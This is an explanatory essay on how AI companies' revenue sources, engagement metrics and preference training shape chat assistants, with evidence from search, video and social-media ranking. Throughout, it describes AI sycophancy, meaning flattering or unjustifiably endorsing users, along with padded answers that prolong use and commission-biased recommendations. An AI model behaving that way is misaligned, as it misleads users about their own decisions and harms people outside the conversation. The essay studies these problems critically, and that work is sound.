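# Commercial incentives and the alignment of AI models with their users' interests

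## What are a user's interests, and how do AI companies earn money from users?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are commercial products. Their makers spend very large sums building and running them, and earn money when people subscribe, businesses buy access, or advertisers pay to reach users. In AI research, "alignment" means the fit between how a system behaves and what people want or need from it. Commercial incentives can improve or worsen that fit. A company that depends on revenue from its customers has good reason to build a model that is useful to them. It also has reason to build one they enjoy, return to and pay for, which may not be the same model.

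Whether commercial incentives align an AI model with its users' interests depends partly on what one takes those interests to be. Suppose someone writes a furious resignation letter after a bad meeting, shows it to a chat assistant and asks whether to send it. The assistant could call the letter brave and offer to sharpen the last paragraph. Or it could point out that the letter accuses a manager by name, ask whether the writer has another job lined up, and suggest waiting until morning.

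### Serving the person with the letter

The company can most easily observe what the person clicks on. They may give the warm answer a thumbs-up, spend twenty more minutes polishing the letter, and come back the next day. Engagement is a measure of this kind of use across many people, in messages sent, time spent or days active. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given period. Both are easy to record, but the company cannot learn from either whether sending the letter was a mistake.

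What the person says they want may be different. "Just fix the grammar, I don't need a lecture" is a stated preference, and it deserves weight because the job and the letter are theirs. But they typed it while angry. A week later, calm and with their savings and notice period in front of them, they may wish the assistant had slowed them down, or they may be glad it didn't. Whichever view they reach then is what they endorse on reflection. What benefits them can differ from that view, because it depends on how their income, health and working life actually go. Reflection is usually a decent guide to benefit, but somebody might conclude after careful thought that they ought to stay, and then spend three more years in a job that makes them ill.

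People use "alignment with the user" to mean different things. A model aligned with clicks is one that people rate highly and return to, while a model aligned with stated wishes follows instructions. A more demanding standard is the user's interests, meaning what would benefit the user on reflection and over time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which urges AI companies to offer an optional mode built around long-term well-being, uses a similar standard. It focuses on outcomes that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, progress towards a goal or more accurate beliefs. The paper also observes that when people want working code or a clear explanation, they can judge success on the spot, and what pleases them is mostly what helps them. The two diverge when people ask about their relationships, hard decisions and long-term plans.

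This standard could lead to paternalism. An assistant that refuses to proofread a resignation letter because it considers the resignation unwise doesn't serve the user well. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role: a "concierge" that does the task, a "collaborator" that thinks it through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for any objections, and the user could overrule it. That seems right, but the users who most need a coach may well choose the concierge.

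The letter also affects people outside the conversation. It might falsely accuse a colleague or reveal confidential details about a client. A model has duties to these people too, and Anderson and colleagues note that training on the current user's satisfaction mostly ignores such effects. So a model is sometimes right to refuse a request, even though refusing does nothing for the user.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Anderson and colleagues define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and they distinguish it from empathy. If a user wants to send a resignation letter, "That sounds like a miserable month" expresses sympathy without endorsing the decision. "You're right, send it" is sycophantic if the assistant knows nothing about the user's finances, but it is good advice if the user has a signed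 offer from another employer and the letter is civil. Tone alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is sycophantic.

### How a company makes and changes a chat model

A developer first trains a chat model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts well. At that point the model could continue the resignation letter, but it would not reliably answer questions about it. Post-training then teaches the model to respond as an assistant. Developers typically show it examples of good answers, then train it on comparisons between answers.

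For a comparison, the model writes two answers to the same message, say the warm one and the cautious one, and a rater picks the better. The rater may be a contractor or an ordinary user. A large collection of such choices makes up the preference data. The developer uses it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a message and an answer and returns a score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores stands for how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

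P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that raters would be equally likely to choose either answer, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. The chat model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model, and some have another AI model rate answers against written principles. All of these methods use comparisons between answers to train the chat model to produce the preferred kind.

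These raters judge the answer without seeing how it affected the person who received it. Training can also exaggerate the raters' preferences. If six in ten raters prefer the warm answer, the reward model will score it a little higher, and a chat model trained to raise its score may end up giving the warm answer nearly every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this shift but does not reverse it.

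After training, the company running a model can still change its behaviour through the system prompt, which is text the company supplies before the user's first message. A line such as "do not comment on career decisions unless asked" could change the model's response to the letter that same afternoon. Businesses that build products on another company's model write their own system prompts, so the same model can work as a bank's help desk and as a character in a romance app.

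Before releasing a new version of a model to everyone, a company can run an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions. Half a million people might get the new model for two weeks while another half million keep the old one. The company then compares thumbs-up rates, messages per person and the share of users who return the following week. Because the groups are random, a difference between them is good evidence that the new model caused it.

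But this evidence covers only what the company measured in those two weeks. If the new model led more people to quit their jobs and regret it, that would take months to emerge, and somebody would have to ask them. Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem. Companies therefore rely on proxies, which are easily counted measures that stand in for what they cannot measure. Commercial aims can influence the choice of proxy, the instructions to raters and the wording of the system prompt.

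### Who pays, and for what

AI companies draw on several sources of revenue, and each one rewards somewhat different behaviour from users.

| Source | Who pays | What raises revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | The user, usually a fixed monthly price | Upgrading to a dearer plan; not cancelling |
| Business and developer use | An employer, or a firm building its own product on the model | More staff accounts; more text processed; renewed contracts |
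| Advertising | The advertiser | More occasions to show an advertisement; more clicks and purchases |
| Shopping commissions | The merchant, as a share of the sale | Completed purchases |
| Companion apps | Mostly the user, through subscriptions and extras inside the app | Returning often; attachment to a character; buying extras |

A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing more from extra messages, which use computing power, unless the user hits a limit and moves to a more expensive plan. Its revenue depends on subscribers thinking the product is worth keeping when the next charge goes through. With usage-based pricing, the company earns more on each task if its model is wordier, at least until the buyer compares bills and switches provider. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes Anthropic's largest sales channel as access for developers and businesses who pay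 per token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Anderson and colleagues list both usage-based pricing and retention targets as incentives that reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better.

When AI companies sell to businesses, the user is often not the one paying. If our letter-writer uses a work account, the AI company's customer is the employer they are about to leave.

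Services funded by advertising are designed so that advertisers pay instead of users. In the search business, revenue is roughly the number of paid clicks times the price of a click. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that Google's paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the cost per click rose 4%. Together, these increases give growth of about 12%, which matches the figure for the company's search revenue in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A search that ends without a click on an advertisement brings in no revenue, even if it served the user well.

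AI companies earn commissions only when users buy something, and so far there are few such sales. According to the investment research firm Sacra, OpenAI began a limited American rollout of ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for adult subscribers to its Pro plan who use Dots, its always-on agent. *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, put AI's share of Black Friday payments below 1%. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to, charge in familiar ways, but the customer pays for the relationship itself. Somebody who returns every evening to complain about the same manager is a good customer for such an app, and might become less valuable to the company if the grievance were resolved.

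The three largest American developers of chat assistants rely on these sources to very different degrees. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported from remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that business customers supplied more than half of that revenue, a share the company had expected to reach only by the end of the year.

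Anthropic appears to earn most of its revenue from businesses. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put their share at 80% in June, an outside estimate made before the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale was public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes first-half revenue of $16.3 billion from that prospectus, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. Consumers explain little of this growth. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* included a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named the coding tool Claude Code as the biggest driver. Buyers can often check quickly whether code works, so a good deal of Anthropic's income comes from requests where pleasing customers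 is nearly the same as helping them.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, still makes its money mainly from advertising. According to Xinhua, its third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion. About half ($63.4 billion) came from search and related products, and about a quarter ($30.7 billion) came from cloud computing, where businesses rent its AI models and machines. The Gemini app has a billion users, but these figures do not show how much it earns.

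However, revenue shares are a poor guide to who uses the product. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve. The subscriber total includes business plans, so it overstates how many individuals pay, and OpenAI has not published the split. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gave figures for consumer subscribers alone in February, with more than 50 million among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

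The large majority of users who pay nothing still cost money to serve, and OpenAI is under pressure to earn more. It reportedly wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Advertising is one way to raise revenue, and OpenAI shows advertisements only to people on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) examines OpenAI's own data on what people ask, which come from automated sorting of a million consumer messages a month. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan had nothing to do with work, compared with 57.6% on Go. The largest topic across all consumer plans was practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to questions as well as personal advice. Most of these requests are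 surely mundane, but many of the users who pay no subscription are asking for help with their own lives rather than their employer's business, and advertising is OpenAI's most direct source of income from them.

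## Why might a profitable model serve its users badly?

The worry about commercial incentives rests on five premises:

1. Companies keep the versions of a model that raise revenue.
2. Revenue follows things a company can measure, namely users' approval, how much they use the product, or what advertisers pay.
3. These measures sometimes part from users' interests.
4. Users cannot easily detect the gap.
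5. Competition punishes a company that forgoes the gain.

If all five conditions hold for a product, its maker will tend to sell a model that serves users worse than another it could have built, and the market won't correct this. But all five could easily hold for a companion app while most of them don't hold for a coding tool.

The first premise is the least controversial, although companies also choose models because they do well on technical tests or because safety staff insist on a change. It would be false of a company whose owners were content to earn less for years. It can hold even if nobody thinks about revenue at each release, because a company that gives more staff and computing power to whichever products are growing will get much the same result.

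Whether the second premise holds depends on the customer. When a business buys working code, revenue follows the benefit itself, so the argument doesn't apply. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in everyday tasks, warns that ratings are a less reliable guide to benefit.

Flattery may not earn users' approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still drew people with opposite leanings closer together and reduced their errors on questions that had a right answer. Participants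 rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale and were slightly less willing to use it again.

So extra flattery earned the chatbot nothing. However, the experiment didn't test a chatbot more candid than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether candour would cost a company anything. The decisions were also exercises set by researchers, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is at stake.

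### Impulse and reflection

People can keep returning to something that does them little good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping somebody would take them away.

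Their mathematical model describes a user working through a stream of posts or videos. The user's reflective self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that this self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But the user also has an impulsive self, and with probability p an item hooks that self and the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

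Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user looks at five items and gets a benefit of 5. When p is 0.5, the session grows to six items and the benefit falls to 4. When p is five-sixths, the session grows to ten items and the benefit falls to zero. If p is any higher, the user quits altogether, so a platform that raises moreishness to get the longest possible session gives its users no benefit.

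The platform could also have reached ten items by making its content interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.9 and p stays at zero, the session is ten items long, but the benefit is 10. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement and benefit can diverge without any extra moreishness, when content takes longer but is worth less per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes six exchanges to do a job that needed one has the same fault.

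The model fits a video feed better than a chat assistant, because a chat user has to write the next message. Kleinberg and colleagues note that having to make a choice interrupts the impulsive self, though previews of what comes next can trigger it again. An answer that ends by offering to continue works a little like a preview. The impulse to continue is probably weak for somebody fixing a spreadsheet and stronger for somebody talking to a companion character late at night. Where that impulse is absent and answers are about equally valuable, how much people use an assistant is a good guide to how much they benefit from it, and the third premise fails.

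### Somebody else pays

A second reason for the gap is that the money may come from someone other than the user. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser, such as a mortgage broker, who earns commissions from two rival firms. The adviser knows better than the customer which product is likely to suit, and recommends product A whenever

Chance that A is the better fit ≥ 1/2 − (commission from A − commission from B)/(2w)

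Here w is how much the adviser cares, in money terms, about the customer getting the more suitable product. The adviser can care because of fines or conscience, and Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* adds repeat business and word of mouth as reasons.

If A pays $20 more than B and w is $50, the threshold is 0.3, so the adviser recommends A even to a customer for whom B has up to a 70% chance of being the better fit. If w is $200, the threshold rises to 0.45. When both firms pay the same, it is 0.5 however large the commissions are. The bias comes from the difference in payments, so it is a particular risk for a shopping assistant that earns a commission from only one of two rival shops.

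Customers in this model know that commissions influence the advice. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2010), by the same economists, considers customers who take advice at face value. The adviser charges these customers nothing up front, but they pay higher product prices and get worse recommendations. This arrangement is uncomfortably similar to a free assistant that earns commissions. With wary customers, though, commissions can improve advice by giving the adviser a reason to find out whether a specialised product suits anyone. *A model of biased intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) also finds that bias can help consumers. The firm that an intermediary favours has reason to offer a better deal than its rival when sellers' and consumers' interests align, but it offers a worse one when they conflict.

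When advertisers pay by the view, a company gains from creating more opportunities to show advertisements, not from slanting recommendations in this way. That incentive brings back the problem of engagement. Advertising also affects people who never see it. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) describes how putting advertisements in a cheaper plan brings in money and lets the platform charge more for its better plans. Such a company has some reason not to make its free plan too pleasant.

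### Harm to people outside the conversation

If a model helps a user write a resignation letter that falsely accuses a colleague, the colleague is harmed but doesn't rate the answer or renew the subscription. Economists call such harm to a third party an externality. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one designed to be the opposite. Part of the resulting harm falls on the other person in the conflict. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one can operate even when the user understands the product perfectly and is happy with it. Better information for users would not solve the problem, and might even help them find the most obliging assistant.

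### Advice that nobody can check

The fourth premise is that users cannot easily detect the gap. They often can with code, but much advice is harder to check. Someone who quits a job after an assistant encourages them to never sees how the next year would have gone had they stayed. Economists call something a credence good when some of its attributes "remain undetected even after consumption" (*Contesting fake news*, 2025). Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

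*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) sets out the standard prediction for such markets when the expert will never see the customer again and faces neither liability nor any check on the treatment. The expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the price of the expensive one. Competition brings the price down, but customers with a serious problem still get too little treatment. Customers know this and come anyway, because on average they do better than they would with no treatment. Repeat use of an assistant therefore shows only that it is better than nothing, not that it gives good advice.

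Delayed harms are particularly hard to trace. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one that few users would blame on a chatbot, since they would instead notice that spending time with their friends took more effort. Users can also feel more certain without being better informed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more flattering chatbot raised people's confidence in their decisions more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

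Similarly, users can't discount commercial influence they cannot perceive, as Qiu and Mei (2026) point out in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. A user may spot a product's name in an answer, but a change in emphasis or an omitted alternative is much harder to notice.

The premise would be false if users could easily check a model's answers and did so. Asking a rival assistant the same question takes only a minute, but its answer may repeat the first one's bias. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, and on average every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit of eighteen models which found that shared training data and methods make them unreliable as independent checks on each other.

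*Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a self-interested platform whose recommendations do not necessarily improve when consumers' checking costs fall. Lower costs can even leave consumers as a whole worse off, particularly when checking is extremely costly for some of them.

### Whether competition punishes restraint

According to the fifth premise, competition here harms customers, though people usually expect it to protect them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that either can happen. In its model, platforms are free and earn money from attention. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, and a more addictive service is less worth joining but holds more of a user's attention once they have joined.

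If a user has very little spare time, a single platform already gets all of it and gains nothing by being addictive. When a second platform enters, each can take time from the other, so both become more addictive, leaving the user worse off than under monopoly. But if the user has plenty of time, a single platform raises addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile, and a rival helps by giving the user somewhere else to go. Competition therefore harms users only when their attention is scarce, or under some similar condition.

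When addictive features are costly enough to build, platforms can all earn more by agreeing to limit them, even though each would lose by holding back alone. A company in that market could sincerely ask for regulation while doing what it wanted banned. Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms don't make their services addictive at all when they earn only from a price that doesn't depend on use. That favours flat subscriptions, although in some cases users are still better off when platforms compete for attention, because each platform has to offer more to keep users from going to the others.

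Competition can have stranger effects. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) finds that when one platform makes its content more addictive, this can lead a competitor to show fewer advertisements.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024, based on the models' first answers to 60 standard messages. They suggest that companies may already have matched the level of sycophancy users like. If so, competition is neither making models more sycophantic nor making them candid.

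### A worked example

Suppose a company has a candid and a flattering version of the same assistant. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 70% | 80% |
| Days of use per month | 10 | 13 |
| Users who return the next month | 95% | 96% |
| Benefit to the user per month, before any price | $30 | $10 |

Each day of use costs the company $0.40 in computing. With a $20 monthly subscription, the company makes a monthly profit of $16 on a user of the candid version and $14.80 on a user of the flattering one. If the company sells advertising instead, it earns $0.60 per day of use, or $0.20 after computing costs, for a monthly profit of $2 on a user of the candid version and $2.60 on a user of the flattering one.

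If a share r of users returns each month, the average user stays for (1 − r¹²)/(1 − r) months of the first year. That is 9.2 months for the candid version and 9.7 for the flattering one. Multiplying by monthly profit gives the one-year figures below. The three-year figures assume that everyone still using the flattering version after a year discovers the difference and leaves.

| Profit per starting user | Candid | Flattering | Company ships |
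|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, one year | $147 | $143 | Candid |
| Advertising, one year | $18 | $25 | Flattering |
| Subscription, three years, with discovery | $270 | $143 | Candid |
| Advertising, three years, with discovery | $34 | $25 | Candid |

A small change in retention would reverse the subscription result. If 97% of users of the flattering version returned each month instead of 96%, that version would earn $151 in the first year and the company would ship it. The average subscriber would then pay about $204 for $102 worth of help.

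Discovery also has less effect than the table suggests. A subscriber who learns that they are paying $20 for $10 of benefit has good reason to cancel. A free user is still $10 better off than with no assistant, and has reason to leave only if somebody offers a more candid one. If nobody left, the flattering version would earn $50 per user from advertising over three years. About two-thirds of the remaining users would have to leave at the end of the first year for the candid version to earn more. Even then, a company that needed to show growth this year might ship the flattering version.

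### Exploitation and drift

Now suppose that the company sells subscriptions and runs a two-week A/B test. The flattering version gets more approval and 30% more days of use, but the test is too short to show much of the difference in monthly return rates, so the product team ships the flattering version. Over the year, the company earns slightly less than it would have from the candid version, and its users are much worse off, though nobody intended this.

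A company can drift away from its users' interests without being greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a platform that wants only to make its users happy but goes wrong because it can observe only their behavior. They point out that an altruistic outsider who built a browser tool to reorder people's feeds would make the same mistake if engagement were the only data available.

Exploitation, unlike drift, requires knowing that the customer is likely to be worse off. Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser knows which product is likely to suit the customer and recommends the other one for the money. An AI company does something similar if its own surveys show that a version leaves people worse off and it keeps that version because it sells. Better measurement can correct drift, but a company that already knows about the problem needs a reason to fix it.

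Companies can find out whether people use their product because they value it or on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session whether it was time well spent, and checking whether fewer people visit while those who do stay longer. A platform can also suggest a break, and if many people leave at that point, they were probably staying on impulse. The hardest company to judge is one that never runs such checks because it doesn't want to know the results.

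### When profit and users' interests coincide

Leaving aside harm to other people, profit and users' interests can coincide in two ways. The simpler is for revenue to rise and fall with the benefit to users. This happens when the user pays and can judge the result quickly, and when the price gives the company no reason to prolong the work. It can also happen when a company earns money from engagement, provided that engagement tracks benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much the user can lose when a platform maximises engagement:

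Loss ≤ 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here α is the highest moreishness of any content on offer, β is the most that the content's value can differ from a typical value v₀, and T is the length of a session with the content that serves the user best. If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and T is five items, the loss is at most about 0.6. That loss would be tolerable in the earlier example, where the user's benefit was about 5. Commissions leave advice neutral if rival sellers pay the same amount.

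If a company profits from serving its users badly, the risk of losing them will deter it only if enough would notice and leave that it would lose more than it gained. Users need a better rival that is easy to switch to, and the company has to care about its income several years from now. A company with a reputation to protect has more to lose. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which studies how AI providers could overcharge for text that buyers can't check, therefore raises a concern about the growing number of small providers. Liability can have some of the same effect, since a company that must pay for bad advice has a financial reason to avoid giving it. *Three Ceilings* notes that a warranty can also signal quality that buyers cannot see.

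Perfectly informed users, flat prices and strong competition would not protect the colleague named in the letter. A company could have all three and still earn more by helping with the accusation. Protecting people outside the conversation requires either laws or companies that are willing to lose sales.

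## What did optimising for engagement do in search, video and social media?

Google, YouTube and Facebook, funded mostly by advertising, spent years using A/B tests to choose between versions of their products. Some of what they learned has become public through company announcements, leaked documents, court cases and academic experiments. These companies faced many of the choices that AI developers face now, and researchers have had longer to see the results of their choices.

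### Search advertising

Google's founders worried about advertising before they sold any. In 1998, Brin and Page described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, with an appendix on advertising that Battelle (2007) later reprinted in *For What It's Worth*. One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine that took money from phone advertisers would have trouble defending that result to them. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", and thought this bias would be hard to detect because even experts struggle to evaluate search engines.

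Google began selling advertisements two years later, labelling them and keeping them separate from the ordinary results. This protected the ranking from advertisers better than Brin and Page had expected, but the company still had to decide how many advertisements to show.

An ordinary A/B test makes extra advertisements look good, since people click on some of them and revenue rises straight away. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who worked at Google, explained in *Focusing on the Long-term* why this can mislead. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which takes longer than a normal test. To measure the learning, the researchers gave one random group a different set of advertisements for an extended period, then showed both groups the same ones. If the first group still clicked less often, the difference had to come from what its members had learned. The paper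 breaks revenue down like this:

Revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra advertisements raise clicks by 6% in the first fortnight, but people later become 8% less likely to click on any advertisement. Revenue ends up about 2.5% lower (1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975), although a fortnight's test showed a gain. In Google's real data, the decline in people's likelihood of clicking was large enough that the company halved the advertising on its mobile search pages. It also changed its advertising auction to give more weight to quality.

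This is good evidence that a company can do better by annoying its users less, though it comes from Google's own staff and outsiders can't check the data. Showing fewer poor advertisements worked because users noticed them and reacted in a way that cost Google money. Users may not react like that to a decline in the product itself, because they can easily ignore an advertisement but have to find a better search engine before they leave. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, cited a 2020 company study which found that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

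### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

Changing the proxy a company optimises for can help both the company and its users. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how engineers in 2011 used machine learning to make YouTube's recommendations earn as many clicks as possible. Views surged, but the team then noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing them, partly because the recommendations were often a bad match. The system also rewarded misleading packaging, such as the cleavage thumbnails that YouTube itself joked about when it explained the change.

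In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much viewing time they would add, and in October it did the same for search. It summed up the experimental results of the search change as "less clicking, more watching". According to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, early figures showed that views had been falling since January and total time on the site was also down, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. YouTube accepted the fall in views because it trusted watch time more as a measure. It also had commercial reasons. In a note to video makers that September, YouTube (2012) said that focusing on watch time improved engagement and gave them more opportunities to earn revenue.

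Watch time is better than clicks at catching videos that people abandon after ten seconds, but for the reasons Kleinberg and colleagues gave, it is no better at distinguishing a satisfying evening from one the viewer regrets. The "positive" results that YouTube announced were measures of clicking and watching, so they can't establish whether viewers were better off. *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from the video analytics company Tubular Labs, reports that YouTube later added viewer surveys, likes and shares to its signals. The important question is how much weight the surveys carry against minutes watched, which the guide doesn't specify.

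### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a more ambitious change. The news feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other over videos that people watched passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company appeared to be giving up engagement for the sake of its users.

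Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported from leaked internal documents that managers had also been worried about a decline in commenting and sharing. The new system awarded points for predicted interactions: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment. An angry argument under a post could therefore raise its ranking more than many likes would.

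Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. People who wrote posts for a living adapted to the ranking. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80%. Facebook staff proposed removing the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company did so for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it meant a material loss of the interactions the system was built to produce. A Facebook spokesperson replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

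Facebook did eventually fix its treatment of the angry-face reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company reduced the reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook didn't fall. For three years the extra weight had made the feed worse and apparently earned the company nothing. That looks like drift, whereas refusing a known fix because it would reduce interactions is closer to exploitation. Leaked documents are a selective source, though, and much of this internal research described what spread on Facebook without testing how it affected readers.

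### Do people want what a ranked feed shows them?

Outside researchers have tested this on Twitter, now called X. In early 2023, its ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users that February. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to see more like each one.

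People preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the usual spread of the ratings. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have considered it a clear success.

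Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They contained more hostility to the reader's political opponents, and reading them left people feeling worse about those opponents. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. None of these effects on readers was larger than 0.3 standard deviations across all tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, on the reasonable assumption that a company testing for retention would end up favouring pleasant feelings.

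The researchers then rebuilt each person's feed from the tweets that person had said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because people had screened out the other side. Hostility towards their own side dropped, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about as common as before. Asking users what they want may therefore do little for the people attacked in their feeds. The problem shrank considerably when the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one.

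The audit is a snapshot in which each person's pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It is still the most direct comparison, on a real product, of what people engage with and what they say they want.

### Experiments that found no political effect

Content that makes someone angry for a moment may not change them. Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest test of this on both platforms around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones for three months. The analysis covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

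Users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the ranking served its commercial purpose of keeping people there. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that Meta's ranking had been filtering out some of each. Their political polarisation, political knowledge and dislike of the other party didn't change significantly.

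In a companion study, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which is close to the fix that Facebook's own staff had wanted. They again found no consistent effect on polarisation. The change meant that people saw less untrustworthy news, but it also left them knowing less about current events.

Milli and colleagues note that studies of YouTube found viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they had gone looking for them. Many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos step by step.

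These results rule out the simple claim that an engagement-ranked feed radicalises an ordinary user within weeks. They are weaker evidence about longer-term effects. Volunteers who switched to chronological feeds were still reading posts by people who had learned to write for the ranking, like the Polish party's staff, and no experiment on individuals can remove that influence. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also pointed out that Facebook had emergency measures in place during the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ranked feed. The chronological feed was therefore compared with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

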